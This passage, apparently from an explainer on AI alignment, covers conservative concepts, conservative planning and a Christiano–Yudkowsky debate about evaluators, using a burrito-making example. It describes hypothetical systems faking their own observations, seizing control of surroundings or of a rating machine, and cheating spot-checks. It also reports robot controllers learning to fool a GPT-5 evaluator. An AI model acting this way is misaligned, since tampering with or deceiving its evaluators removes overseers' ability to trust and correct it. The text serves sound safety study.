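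This fails if the system connects itself to a virtual reality that also fakes all its future observations. Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring descriptions to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual reality, it could still look around and find no sandwich, so its description is far from the goal. If descriptions can't change abruptly, the description should still be far from the goal a moment later. They consider the idea plausible but say it needs formal and experimental work.

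The size principle could help once the system has such descriptions. Every training case had a real sandwich and normally working sensors, so the narrowest simple concept requires both. But if size means the share of ordinary situations that a concept covers, faked sandwiches are so rare that excluding them barely shrinks the concept, as with poisoned burritos.

### Conservative planning

A system can also make an ordinary burrito in a dangerous way. In *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Armstrong qualifies the idea that normal values are safe. Suppose a system gets a reward of −(v − 15)<sup>2</sup>, which is highest when v is 15. Its expected reward is then

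−(average of v − 15)<sup>2</sup> − variance of v

Once the average is 15, the system can gain only by reducing the variance, and it might take control of its surroundings to do so. A system that maximises the probability that a burrito stays within the examples' range has a similar incentive. It could raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.999999 by locking everyone out of the kitchen. A system that only has to reach a probability of 0.99 has less reason to do this, although it is more likely to make something near the boundary.

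Arbital therefore proposes conservative planning, in which a plan's steps must also resemble plans that people have approved or events that normally happen. The system would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble the burrito. If only an unusual step will work, the system could flag that step and ask the user about it.

Ordinary methods can still be terrible. In Arbital's example, a system with a conservative concept of smiles and a conservative planner wouldn't invent a new drug or build living heads with nanotechnology, but it might give people heroin, since existing drugs already cause smiles.

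Staying close to ordinary methods can also protect people from rare dangers that the concept fails to exclude. Suppose a system considers burritos that ordinary cooks would make, in random order, and copies the first one that fits its concept. If a tenth of them fit and one in ten million is poisoned, the system will copy a poisoned one at most one time in a million, even if every poisoned burrito fits the concept. The size principle is nearly useless against poison because poison is so rare, but here that rarity protects the user. The protection disappears if the system instead searches all possible burritos for the cheapest one. The method also can't produce anything that ordinary cooks wouldn't make.

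A system that searches hard for the best plan among the conservative ones may also find a loophole in the definition of "conservative". Arbital suggests treating an item as exceptional if it is the only apparently conservative item with some other property the system is searching for. For example, if one normal-looking burrito design were far cheaper than all the others, the system would treat that as a warning. However, everything the system plans is exceptional in at least one way, because the system planned it.

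### Christiano and Yudkowsky on who should do the work

Christiano's doubt that conservative concepts need separate work comes from a 2016 exchange on Arbital, where he distinguished two hopes. One is that a system will extend the concept "burrito" from its examples to new cases as its designers intended. Christiano felt hopeless about this, though he called Yudkowsky's optimism defensible.

The other hope relies on an evaluator, a process that people can run to decide whether something is a burrito. The concept then means "whatever the evaluator would accept, given enough time", and the system only has to avoid mistakes about what it would accept. Christiano argued that if "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a capable learner will find it unaided, because making things that are definitely burritos is a reliable way to earn a high reward. Researchers could then rely on the learning algorithm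 to produce cautious behaviour.

Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal standard for them, which might have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was imagining a rating machine that nobody could tamper with. A system might seize control of the machine's output, or use a poison its builders didn't know about.

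Christiano answered that the main question was how powerful the judge had to be. He agreed that it would be hard to build if it had to be vastly more capable than the system making the burritos, but he thought it probably needed to be only modestly more capable. If people evaluate 1% of the burritos, the judge can use 50 times as much computing power on each one as the producer does and still use only half as much in total. He didn't think it was enough to ask such a judge for its opinion, and he called finding a strategy that works the biggest open problem for his approach.

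Checking 1% of the burritos also requires large penalties. The penalty for a failed check must be more than 100 times the effort saved by making a bad burrito, or the producer will gain on average by cheating. And 99% of the bad burritos would go unchecked, so the producer has to learn in a setting where nobody eats them.

The drawer experiment supports Christiano's claim about what happens with a good evaluator. When the simulator supplied the correct reward, the robot improved without opening the wrong drawer much more often, and nobody had to give it a narrow concept of "middle drawer". But this was an easy case, because both drawers came up often during training.

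The other robot experiments show how hard it is to get such an evaluator. GPT-5 was far more generally capable than a robot controller that started with random movements, yet the controller often learned to fool it. A system can find an evaluator's mistakes by trial and error, without understanding the evaluator. So even an evaluator that is more capable than the producer needs to be reliable on the unusual cases that the producer's search finds.

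Yudkowsky's approach needs the examples and the prior to put the boundary in the right place, though it doesn't need an evaluator that can recognise every poison. With five examples and 100 measurements, the formula for ranges ranks a possibly lethal burrito far above a harmless one. To correct this, the learner would need to know which measurements matter, and it can't learn that from the five burritos.

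A system could still use both approaches together. Christiano granted that methods for detecting ambiguous cases might help a learner avoid mistakes, and said that he and Yudkowsky might not really disagree about this. A judge is usually most reliable on cases like those its builders tested, so a producer that stays close to its examples gives the judge fewer chances to be wrong.
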